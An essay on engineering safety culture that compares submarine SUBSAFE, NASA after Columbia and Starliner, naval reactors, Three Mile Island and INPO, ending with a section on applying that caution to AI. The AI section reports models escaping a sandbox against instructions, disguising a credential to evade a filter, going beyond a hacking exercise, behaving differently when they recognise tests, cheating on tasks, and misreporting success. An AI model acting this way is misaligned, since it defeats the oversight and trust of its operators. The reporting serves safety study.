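Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. Since 1963 it has lost one, the *Scorpion*. At the earlier rate it would have lost about twenty.

This comparison exaggerates what SUBSAFE achieved, because submarines were already getting safer. Between the Second World War and the loss of the *Thresher*, the Navy lost two other submarines, the *Cochino* after battery explosions in 1949 and the *Stickleback* after a collision in 1958. Better pipe joints would not have saved either one. More direct evidence came in January 2005, when the submarine *San Francisco* ran into an undersea mountain at high speed. The collision killed one sailor and tore open the forward ballast tanks, but the pressure hull held and the crew got the ship to the surface.

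The *Scorpion*, which SUBSAFE had never certified, sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy had shortened its last overhaul to get it back to sea sooner, putting off much of the safety work, and had limited its diving depth. Sullivan said the evidence indicated that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss, though nobody has established the cause. The Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine, but only five years after the *Thresher* sank, it was willing to send out an uncertified one because it needed the ship.

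The program also deteriorated for a time. In 1984 the Navy ordered a full evaluation, and a year later it set up a separate office to audit SUBSAFE work. The auditors found discrepancies, and several components failed. A group of senior engineers then reviewed the program, with added urgency after the shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986. They found an "unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success" and saw that people were starting to treat the standards as goals. By then the Navy had gone more than fifteen years without losing a submarine. The Navy found the complacency before it killed anyone, which is probably the best evidence that the program could detect its own problems.

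### Why the Columbia investigators turned to the Navy

The shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the left wing about 82 seconds after launch, and hot gas entered through the damage. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and NASA had gradually reclassified the foam loss as a maintenance problem. When engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without pictures that might have shown the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that NASA had inverted the burden of proof, since it should have required proof that a flight was safe.

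The Board concluded that NASA's organization had contributed as much to the accident as the foam. It looked for organizations that ran similarly dangerous machines with few accidents, and chose Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks Air Force rockets before launch. Submarines and spacecraft both depend on complex systems to keep people alive in hostile environments, and NASA had already begun comparing itself with the Navy.

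The Board reported that rockets checked by the Aerospace Corporation had a 2.9 percent failure rate, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial ones, though differences between the rockets could account for some of that gap.

NASA and SUBSAFE differed most clearly in how they handled waivers, which allow the use of a part that doesn't meet a requirement. The shuttle had 3,233 waivers for components whose failure would destroy the vehicle and kill its crew, and more than a third of them had gone ten years without review. The shuttle program granted these waivers itself, under pressure to keep to a launch schedule. SUBSAFE granted few waivers, and its program managers couldn't approve their own.

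The Board therefore recommended an independent technical engineering authority, which alone could grant waivers to the shuttle's technical standards. It would decide what counted as an anomaly, so a manager under pressure couldn't redefine falling foam as routine. It would keep the hazard reports and verify independently that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The Board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own funding and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

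At Naval Reactors, the engineers who set requirements are separate from the officers managing a project, but both answer to a director who is responsible for safety, cost and delivery. The Board recommended the same separation for NASA, but without an equivalent of the director. Only the administrator would have authority over both sides, and the administrator is a political appointee who also has to run telescopes, aircraft research and many other programs, and may know little about the disputed part.

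NASA had adopted this sort of reform in name before. After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission asked for a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office within weeks but did not give it that authority.

### What NASA built, and how it changed

NASA announced its Engineering and Safety Center in July 2003, a month before the Board reported. It is based at the Langley research center in Virginia, and headquarters pays for it. The center brings together specialists from across the agency to run their own tests and analyses of a program's hardest problems. It can give a program a second opinion but can't cancel a launch.

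Congress was unimpressed at first. At the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003), committee chairman Sherwood Boehlert worried that NASA was "rushing to meet unrealistic launch dates" and advertising safety changes that addressed none of the Board's findings. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* reports that in October he said NASA's first reorganization ideas fell well short. Admiral Harold Gehman, who had led the Board, predicted at the same hearing that cost and schedule pressures would return in a year or 18 months. He wanted a process that would reveal problems without top managers having to step in.

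NASA set up the independent authority around the end of 2004. The agency's chief engineer held it and delegated parts to "technical warrant holders," a title the Navy's submarine engineers already used. In 2006, after little more than a year, Michael Griffin, an engineer who had become NASA's administrator in April 2005, replaced this arrangement with one that ran through the field centers' engineering departments. The change put the authority closer to people who knew the hardware, but also returned it to the centers that did much of the programs' work.

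Under the later arrangement, the program still doesn't control the technical authorities' salaries. The program manager formally accepts a safety risk, and the technical authority has to concur. If they disagree, the dispute goes up both chains of command and can reach the administrator. In the meantime, the manager may proceed at his own risk.

The system faced a hard test almost at once, in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" for the second shuttle flight since the accident because foam might still break off part of the tank. Griffin overruled them. He reasoned that the crew of a damaged shuttle could wait for rescue aboard the space station, so the main risk was to the vehicle, and that delay would create more schedule pressure later. The two officials did not appeal, and the flight in July went well. Their dissent had reached the top of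 the agency in writing, which the concerns about Columbia never did. But the Board had wanted an authority that would verify launch readiness itself, and the administrator was able to treat the officials' "no-go" as advice.

The shuttle flew 22 more missions after Columbia without losing another crew, which is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing the next 22 safely. NASA had also improved the tank, and crews could now inspect the heat shield in orbit.

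### Starliner and the latest reviews

The pressure Gehman expected was evident again in June 2024, when NASA launched two astronauts in Boeing's Starliner capsule for a one- or two-week visit to the space station. The capsule lost some of its ability to maneuver as it approached. After testing thrusters on the ground, NASA brought the capsule home empty in September, and the astronauts returned in March 2025 on a SpaceX spacecraft.

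In February 2026 NASA classified the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators blamed a combination of hardware failures, gaps in testing, poor leadership and "cultural breakdowns." Administrator Jared Isaacman said NASA had let its goal of having two companies able to carry astronauts influence engineering and operational decisions. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) describes findings that managers ignored dissent and that people berated safety engineers. Someone at NASA could still say no, since the agency refused to put the crew back in the capsule, but it took twenty months to classify the flight as a mishap.

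NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire, took up these problems in its 2025 report. NASA's summary lists technical authority, workforce and budgets among the agency's biggest challenges, and says the panel wants NASA to declare mishaps promptly. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, the panel set out four principles for technical authority: independence from cost and schedule, consistent standards across programs, enough resources, and lasting support from leaders. The Board had called for the first of these more than twenty years earlier.

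The other principles are under strain too. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that cuts will leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960. NASA also now buys many flights from companies that own the spacecraft, and the panel warned that this blurs who is accountable for safety. The consequences for Starliner continue. Howell (2026) reported in *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* that auditors found NASA did not know when it could certify the capsule for astronauts. By September, NASA had postponed the next crewed flight until 2028 to allow more safety redesigns, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

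### Why did SUBSAFE last better?

One difference between the two programs is the power to refuse a waiver. A submarine program manager who wants an exception needs the agreement of both the engineers who own the requirement and the SUBSAFE office. A NASA manager also needs the technical authority's agreement, but can appeal a refusal to an administrator who may be eager to launch.

The source of the checkers' funding seems to matter less than the Board expected. In 2003 the safety office of SUBSAFE, which the Board had called relatively immune to budget pressure, belonged to the same undersea warfare directorate whose head certified overhauled submarines. Sullivan told Congress that his command had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998 for a net gain of only 300, and that he worried about having enough to oversee the work. NASA's technical authorities have had separate funding for two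 decades, and that didn't prevent the mistakes on Starliner.

Whether the requirements can be met probably matters more. The Board noted that SUBSAFE's requirements were achievable. A yard can replace a bad valve or redo a weld, so the Navy can refuse a waiver and still get its submarine later. The shuttle's original specifications required that no foam come off and hit the vehicle, and NASA never met that requirement. An independent authority that enforced it strictly would have grounded the shuttle permanently. Grounding the shuttle also stopped all American human spaceflight, while the Navy still has dozens of other submarines at sea when one is late.

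SUBSAFE is a partial counterexample to Rickover's warning. It has no single director with his powers, and it divides the decision among three offices, which he would have expected to leave nobody responsible. But it borrowed firm standards, evidence, auditors and the power to stop as a set, and applied them to one well-defined danger. It also had advantages that NASA could not copy. The officers who commanded its submarines had passed through Rickover's schools, and many of the engineers and managers who certified the submarines sailed on their first trials.

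## What happened when commercial nuclear power borrowed it?

Commercial nuclear power has borrowed more from Rickover than any other private industry, including his type of reactor, some of his standards and many of his former sailors. Unlike NASA and the Navy's submarine builders, which spent public money, electric utilities have to earn theirs, and they lose revenue every day a power station is idle. Their experience is therefore the closest test of whether his program's habits can survive in a business.

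### Rickover's own power station

In 1953 the Eisenhower administration canceled a planned reactor for an aircraft carrier, and the Atomic Energy Commission turned the project into a civilian power station. Duncan writes that giving the project to Rickover split the commissioners and their staff. Opponents expected him to leave industry little say and thought that once he was in the civilian program, he would be impossible to remove. The Duquesne Light Company provided a site at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, contributed $5 million toward the reactor, and agreed to run the station and buy the steam.

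The contract made Duquesne responsible for the plant as soon as the reactor could bring the turbine up to speed and connect it to the grid. In September 1957 the Commission's Pittsburgh office objected that nobody would have tested the reactor properly at power by then. Philip Fleger, Duquesne's chairman, resented the suggestion that his company couldn't be trusted, because the government had been training the company's operators for three years. In October a reactor at Windscale in England released radioactivity, and Rickover pointed out that British investigators partly blamed the operators' judgment.

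On the night of December 17, with the turbine nearly ready to connect, Rickover stopped the startup. He let it continue only after the agreement guaranteed that his representative in the control room could order a shutdown. The station began supplying electricity the next day, and the arrangement lasted a quarter of a century. Rickover could insist on this term because the government owned the reactor, whereas a utility that had bought its own could have refused.

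### Why utilities kept only the reactor

John McCone, the Atomic Energy Commission's new chairman, toured Rickover's sites in September 1958. He thought the work was magnificent but the methods were too elaborate and expensive for industry to adopt. He also thought many companies were investing heavily in nuclear power without understanding it, hoping that advances in technology would rescue them.

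The companies' choice of fuel shows how their reasoning differed from Rickover's. The Shippingport core surrounded a "seed" of highly enriched uranium with a "blanket" of natural uranium, and Rickover wanted cores like it to last a long time. The companies chose slightly enriched fuel, which was cheaper to make but needed replacing more often. This made sense for a power station, which can refuel when demand is low. However, a company that judges everything by cost will also ask what it gains from a second set of inspectors, whose benefit is hard to see until something goes wrong.

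Rickover also made his methods harder to copy by not letting engineers from the Commission's other reactor programs visit his laboratories freely. Many of them came to dislike his organization without having seen it at work. He did, however, publish technical manuals, and Shippingport opened a school for reactor operators in 1959.

*The Influence of Nautilus and Naval Nuclear Power on Civilian Nuclear Power*, a 2004 Naval Submarine League seminar talk, calls Naval Reactors a "demanding customer," one that knew enough to direct its contractors, make them correct their own weaknesses, and tell whether they had. According to the talk, too many utilities ordered nuclear plants without that knowledge, and the plants were late, over budget and unreliable.

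The Commission then put one of Rickover's best managers, Milton Shaw, in charge of civilian reactor development. Shaw obtained the standards for Shippingport and the quality rules for the carrier *Enterprise*'s eight reactors, and tried to get the industry to adopt them. Companies tended to see such standards as a means of government control. The Commission's regulators applied the quality rules only to systems they considered important to safety, and industry strongly resisted extending them to others.

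### Three Mile Island, minute by minute

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, had been in commercial service for three months when it failed on March 28, 1979. It was a pressurized-water reactor like Rickover's, but far larger.

The pressurizer, a tall tank connected to the loop of water that cools the reactor, was central to the accident. The tank normally holds water with a cushion of steam on top, which keeps the pressure steady. Operators also used its water level to judge how much water was in the whole loop, because no gauge showed the level in the reactor itself.

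| Time from the first failure | Events |
|---|---|
| 0 | The pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left valves closed, so no water got through. |
| 3 to 8 seconds | Pressure rose because the reactor's heat had nowhere to go. A relief valve on the pressurizer opened, and the reactor scrammed. |
| 13 seconds | Pressure had fallen enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. An indicator light went out. This showed only that the valve's power was off, but the operators believed it had closed. |
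| About 2 minutes | The steam generators boiled dry. Emergency pumps started forcing water into the reactor. |
| About 5 minutes | The water level in the pressurizer was still rising. The operators stopped one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other. |
| 8 minutes | An operator found the closed backup valves and opened them. |
| 73 to 100 minutes | The main coolant pumps shook because they were moving a mixture of steam and water. The operators turned them off to protect them, and the core soon began to overheat. |
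| 2 hours 22 minutes | A supervisor who had just arrived suspected the relief valve, and the crew closed a second valve behind it. |

About half the core melted, but the steel vessel around it held and little radioactivity escaped. According to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, some 32,000 gallons of coolant, more than a third of the total, escaped in the first 100 minutes. If the operators had left the emergency pumps running, the damage would have been minor.

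The operators cut the flow because the gauge showed the pressurizer as full while the reactor was losing water. As the pressure fell, water boiled in the hottest parts of the loop, and the steam pushed the remaining water up into the pressurizer toward the leak.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. It found that the relief valve wasn't classified as important to safety because the second valve could close the same pipe, and that the second valve wasn't either because the relief valve was in front of it. So neither valve had to meet the strict quality rules that Shaw had tried to apply more widely.

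### Did naval training mislead the operators?

Several of the operators on duty had served in the nuclear Navy. A common explanation of their mistake is that they had learned there never to let a pressurizer fill with water, or "go solid." Without the steam cushion, a small change in temperature can make the pressure jump and damage equipment. This is a serious danger on a submarine, where the small core needs relatively little cooling after a shutdown. The Three Mile Island reactor produced about 2,700 megawatts of heat at full power and still gave off about 27 megawatts, or one percent, some hours after shutdown, so losing water was a much greater danger there than filling the pressurizer.

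Naval habits may well have contributed to the mistake, but civilian training is enough to explain it. The plant's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, taught operators the same rule, and the plant's procedures included it. The Atomic Insights blog post *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* also argues that the operators acted as trained.

The best evidence is an earlier failure at Davis-Besse, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, in Ohio. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open there and the pressurizer's water level rose. Devanney writes in *A Little Background* that the operators stopped the emergency pumps six minutes in, as their training required. The reactor was at low power, and they found the open valve in time to prevent damage.

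An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned colleagues in early 1978 that the same mistake at full power might uncover a core, and asked for new instructions for operators. Nobody sent the instructions before the accident at Three Mile Island. Naval Reactors' rules would have required a captain to report the stuck valve and headquarters to warn every ship that had one like it.

The accident shows how good training can mislead people who move to a different plant. A rule learned on one machine depends on assumptions about which failures are most dangerous, and operators may not know when those assumptions no longer hold. At Three Mile Island, the pressure was falling while the water level rose, which should have made the operators doubt the gauge. Rickover wanted his sailors to know the reason for each step, but the former sailors had learned the reasons for another reactor, and their civilian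 retraining used a simulator that couldn't reproduce this accident.

Utilities later rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, before they knew the cause. The new procedures also required operators to keep the emergency pumps running until the cooling water was safely below its boiling point.

### Wilkinson and INPO

Rickover declined to judge the accident when he testified two months later. He said not all the facts were known, naval and civilian plants differed significantly, and a government employee shouldn't comment on a matter that might go to court. The chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Joseph Hendrie (1979), thanked him for a copy of the testimony and said he had found the section on operator training particularly helpful.

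The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. The Kemeny commission had concluded that meeting government regulations didn't guarantee safety, and that the industry must also set and police its own standards. INPO's first head was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had commanded the *Nautilus* on its first voyage. Its current chief executive, Robert Willard, is also a retired admiral.

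INPO has 300 employees and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier 2026), an interview with an INPO executive. Its teams, which include people from other utilities, visit each station for a couple of weeks roughly every two years. They watch the operators, question managers and write up each weakness and its causes. They also examine the company's head office, which the NRC doesn't usually do. INPO collects the same performance data from all its stations and sends out reports on failures, which the operators at Three Mile Island had needed after 1977.

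*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the regulation scholar Rees, draws on more than a hundred interviews to explain why companies take these inspections seriously. INPO grades each station and reveals the grades at a private annual meeting of chief executives. The head of a badly run plant is embarrassed in front of the people best able to understand its low grade. INPO's board consists of utility executives, but Rees found that it rarely overruled the staff.

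Bad grades also cost money. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that insurers use INPO's standards as a key reference in deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. The utilities' main property insurer is a mutual company, so the utilities pay for one another's losses. If an accident causes more damage to the public than the reactor owner's insurance covers, federal law requires every reactor owner in the country to contribute.

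INPO's inspectors criticized the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board blaming senior management, and the company's top executives left early the next year. Rees rightly treats the case as a sign of INPO's influence, but INPO got its way only after the government had closed the plant.

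### How much did safety improve?

In 2010, James Ellis, a retired admiral who then ran INPO, told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical American reactor in the early 1980s shut down automatically about seven times a year and produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have. By 2010, he said, it typically had no automatic shutdowns in a year and produced over 91 percent.

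Fewer shutdowns are good for safety, because each one stresses the equipment and gives people a chance to make mistakes. They also save money. Jeff Place, the INPO executive whom Gallier interviewed, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple scram costs about $10 million. At that price, seven a year would cost a plant $70 million. So INPO was asking utilities for many things they had good financial reasons to want anyway.

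It's hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, leaving no non-members for comparison. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* emphasizes that the accident also brought more regulation and tougher enforcement. In the 1990s, competition in electricity markets gave owners more reason to keep plants running, and companies with many reactors bought some of the worst-performing plants. Others closed, which raised the average without making the remaining plants safer. Camacho cites a 1998 MIT study that modeled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns, but a model can't replace a comparison with non-members.

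Experience abroad also complicates INPO's claim. In the mid-1980s, INPO found that American plants were performing worse than those in Germany, France, Japan and Switzerland, which had done better without such an organization. Japan's plants had very few unplanned shutdowns for years before three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011. The usual indicators were evidently a poor guide to whether a plant could survive a large tsunami.

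The accident count doesn't prove that INPO made plants safer either. American power stations have had no core meltdown since 1979, but even if the risk had stayed the same throughout their roughly 5,000 reactor-years, a single accident would have had a one-in-ten chance of falling in the first 500. Rees's detailed account of how INPO changed particular plants is stronger evidence.

INPO's recent figures are good. Almost 70 percent of its stations were in its lowest category of engagement in January 2026, and it wants 90 percent there by 2030. It also aims to halve "consequential events," its term for the forerunners of serious accidents, between 2020 and 2030, and says the industry has beaten the target every year. Nuclear News' *Power & Operations* (2026) reports that the NRC put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its top category for 2025. But when nearly every reactor gets the top grade,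 the grade doesn't help much in finding the next bad plant. Congress's auditors noted in 2006 that fewer than one percent of the performance indicators reported to the NRC showed a problem.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve in 1977, were repairing a cracked tube in the lid of the reactor vessel. They found a hole in the lid about the size of a football. Cooling water had leaked through the crack for years, and the boric acid in it had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held in the reactor's pressure. If it had burst, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency cooling.

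The staff had plenty of warning. Boric acid had piled up on the lid, and workers had not cleaned it all off at earlier refuelings because it was hard to reach. Filters in the building should have lasted weeks, but rust-colored particles clogged them so quickly that staff had to change them every day or two. The staff treated this as a maintenance nuisance.

INPO's teams had visited Davis-Besse repeatedly without finding the problem, and the NRC's indicators for the plant were all satisfactory. NRC staff had worried about cracked tubes at plants of this type and drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of 2001. The company objected to the cost, and the agency let the plant run until mid-February. It then stayed closed for two years. The company's assurances about its earlier inspections turned out to be false, and it later paid a $28 million penalty to avoid prosecution.

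Davis-Besse was a serious failure for INPO because the danger built up slowly at a plant where each inspector could see that the others were satisfied. The company was under pressure to keep producing electricity, and the problem caused neither a shutdown nor an unusual radiation dose. Nobody with authority insisted on looking at the bare metal. Once somebody found the hole, INPO wrote new principles for safety culture and told its members to check their own plants for similar problems, so the lesson reached the industry quickly.

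Plants could also leave known hazards unfixed for years. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 plants had not fully made. One concerned the sump that collects water for emergency cooling. The NRC had declared that problem resolved eleven years earlier, but it had come up four times since. POGO was campaigning against the NRC, and an unfinished improvement isn't necessarily an imminent danger. Still, good INPO grades evidently didn't mean a plant had dealt with every known hazard.

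### The price of secrecy

INPO keeps its grades and reports from the public because it thinks plant staff would be less candid if outsiders could read what they said. The NRC can see the reports, and a group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader sued to get copies from it but finally lost in 1993. INPO didn't cooperate with Rees, who got many of its documents through the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility subject to freedom-of-information law.

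Some supporters of the industry have disagreed with this policy. In 1985 utilities commissioned a review of INPO from senior figures in the industry, who recommended publicly naming both the best plants and those that needed special attention. This was the only recommendation the industry rejected. A National Research Council committee made a similar proposal in 1992.

INPO has a point about candor, since people describe their mistakes more freely to someone who won't publish them. But secrecy also prevents residents near a poorly graded plant from pressing its owner to improve it, and scholars from checking whether grades predict trouble. Publishing the grades but keeping the interviews confidential would address most of both concerns.

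### Do INPO's conditions still hold?

INPO's methods depended on members having a lot to lose from one another's accidents, which is why Rees called utilities hostages of each other. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima, for example, stalled plans for new reactors in the United States and led Germany to abandon nuclear power, though neither country's plants had failed. A startup has less to lose from another company's accident. Public anger could shut down all the reactors of a company that runs a dozen, but a startup with one design can lose only its investors' money, which may run out even without an accident.

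INPO also needed a regulator that could close a plant, as Peach Bottom showed. The NRC relies on INPO to accredit utilities' training programs. Panels of five make those decisions, and at least three members of each panel come from outside the utilities. The NRC's backing of INPO may weaken. In February 2026 NRC staff proposed cutting direct inspection hours at a typical plant by 38 percent, according to Nuclear News. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told Camacho that INPO's process was far more intrusive than the NRC's, and he has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer inspections. The danger is that the NRC would inspect less because INPO inspects so thoroughly, even though utilities listen to INPO partly because the NRC might act.

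Limited competition made it easier to share bad news. In 1979 most utilities had a monopoly in their own region, so one in Ohio lost nothing by telling one in Florida about a faulty pump. INPO survived when many utilities later began competing to sell electricity, which suggests this condition matters less than the other two. But utilities all sell the same product and mostly buy their reactors from the same few manufacturers, while the new companies compete with one another over the reactor itself. Place said they understandably want to protect their designs, and that INPO was drawing up nondisclosure agreements so they could talk.

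Many new reactor companies have held off joining INPO's program for suppliers. In April 2026, only one of nine companies in a Department of Energy program for new reactors, Natura Resources, was a member. Oklo hoped to join that year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because the company didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Still, INPO's program included 11 reactor vendors by that April, and INPO had signed nondisclosure agreements with seven more companies.

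In July TerraPower, which is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as an operating member, according to its *CEO Statement* (2026). TerraPower will need an NRC license to run the reactor, but companies in the Department of Energy's program can start test reactors with the department's authorization. Place said in January that INPO hadn't decided what role it would play in that program. The newcomers are moving quickly. POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026) reported in November that five reactor designs had achieved a chain reaction since June.

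## Can AI be engineered with the same caution as a reactor?

Utilities that borrowed Rickover's habits also ran his type of reactor, but an AI developer would have to apply those habits to a very different machine. A large AI model is a computer program whose behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights. A training process, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly until the model's output matches examples or scores well on practice tasks. The developer can read every weight but can't tell from them what the model will do with a new input.

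Many models now work as agents, using tools such as a command line or a web browser to carry out a task over hours or days. A faulty agent can do damage beyond the bad answers a faulty chatbot gives, such as deleting files.

### The design rules, applied to a model

Rickover preferred materials with a record in the same kind of service. AI developers also reuse network designs, training methods and data, but the weights are the part that must work reliably in service, and further training changes them. A cautious customer could come close to Rickover's rule by sticking with a model that others had used for a year, but would have to do without the newest abilities.

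Rickover's engineers designed for the worst credible conditions. They could list these conditions, such as a failed pump or a nearby explosion, and calculate how hot the fuel would get in each. An AI model's input can be any text, including text from people trying to make it misbehave, so its developers can't list every condition it might face. They can instead assume that the model will do the most harmful thing its permissions allow, and restrict those permissions. Safety then depends on the systems around the model that enforce the restrictions.

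The barriers used to contain AI models don't always hold. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal research model that worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Its instructions were to post its results only on the company's chat system, but the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point, so the sandbox had seemed secure partly because no model had tried very hard to get out.

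A naval reactor has inherent stability because the chain reaction slows by itself when the water gets hotter. Nothing in an AI model's training guarantees a similar effect, and in that case the model responded to an obstacle by trying harder. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, though further training helped. Developers can add permissions that expire or a budget that runs out, but these work more like a scram, or emergency shutdown, than like water that slows the reaction.

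Simplicity is even harder to achieve, because people buy an agent to avoid controlling each step, whereas Rickover wanted people to control the plant directly. A developer can still give an agent few tools and write limits that a person can understand, but simple safeguards may be easy to get around. In another OpenAI case, the model disguised a login credential so that a filter checking single actions would not recognize it. OpenAI then built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. This is probably safer, but it adds another complicated system that can fail.

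Prototype testing suits AI better than reactors in some ways. The Idaho prototype was only a twin of the *Nautilus* plant, but an AI developer can test the same model it will release, and run thousands of tests at once. The difficulty is imitating real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to do this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the release, the researchers ran the same graders on real conversations to check their forecasts.

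The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a kind of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common. A set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. The simulation's predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, though, assuming no change from the previous model worked about as well overall. The worst forecast was for a trick called "calculator hacking," which was 21 times more common than predicted, at 35 per 100,000 replies. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, a kind of problem that Rickover's mocked-up hull in Idaho helped to avoid.

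A prototype also needs a safe place to fail, and the first naval reactor ran in a desert. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a less isolated test, a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave to Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice then but no longer is. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

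### Why the caution may not transfer

The most basic objection is that no settled theory predicts what a model will do. Before a reactor starts up, physicists calculate how far the control rods must come out for the chain reaction to sustain itself, and a reading that departs from the calculation is a reason to stop. AI developers have no such calculation. The 21-fold error came from a test that ran the actual model on realistic material, which is about the best method available.

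Another objection is that a model may recognize a test and behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) notes that frontier models can often tell when they are being tested. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 didn't always put this recognition into words, and by November the company was looking for it with tools that examine a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

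The evidence on direction is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment, which it describes as very tentative, that gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Testers who made their purpose that obvious would have underestimated the cheating rate about fivefold.

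Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its score, but telling it the test's purpose changed the score substantially, with the correct purpose and a false one moving it in opposite directions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. So awareness of being tested doesn't make every test useless, but testers can't assume it is harmless. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

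Naval inspectors have this problem with crews, but never with a pump.

Failures can also repeat across many users at once, because every copy of a model has the same weights. This makes a second copy a poorer backup than a spare pump, since it may make the same mistake as the first. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2 percent.

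Large numbers of users also make rare failures matter. If one conversation in a million ended in serious harm, a service handling 100 million conversations a day would have about 100 such cases daily. A sample of 1.3 million conversations, about the total that Williams and colleagues analyzed, would have a 27 percent chance of containing none. However, a company that runs its own model can correct or withdraw every copy within hours, while the Navy may need years to change a valve throughout the fleet.

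The pace of releases makes all of this harder. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, on June 9, 2026, and the one for Sonnet 5 three weeks later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 is dated July 24. Fable 5.1 followed on September 1, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two more models on November 9. A heavy reactor component can take longer to manufacture than all of these models took together, and its design then stays in service for decades.

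Experience with one model may not apply to the next. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 percent of runs without the sentence about the benchmark and 53 percent with it. peralice had written about models that kept cheating even in an obvious test, but results from Fable 5.2 contradicted that generalization four days later.

### Rickover started without standards too

Naval reactors started in roughly the position that AI is sometimes said to be in now, too new for engineering standards. Rickover told Congress that when design studies began in the late 1940s, there were no standards, design guides or codes for naval reactors. His program had to develop them. He also recalled that early optimism about nuclear power came from hope and from ignorance of the engineering problems.

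Rickover could measure when his materials would fail. Fuel fails at some temperature and steel cracks at some stress, so an engineer can put a sample in a test reactor, find the point of failure and set the limit well below it. Another laboratory can repeat the test. The program had bought 508 reactor cores by 1979, which gave it many chances to find out whether a standard was wrong. Rickover could also rely on physics that was largely understood, while AI may still lack an equivalent.

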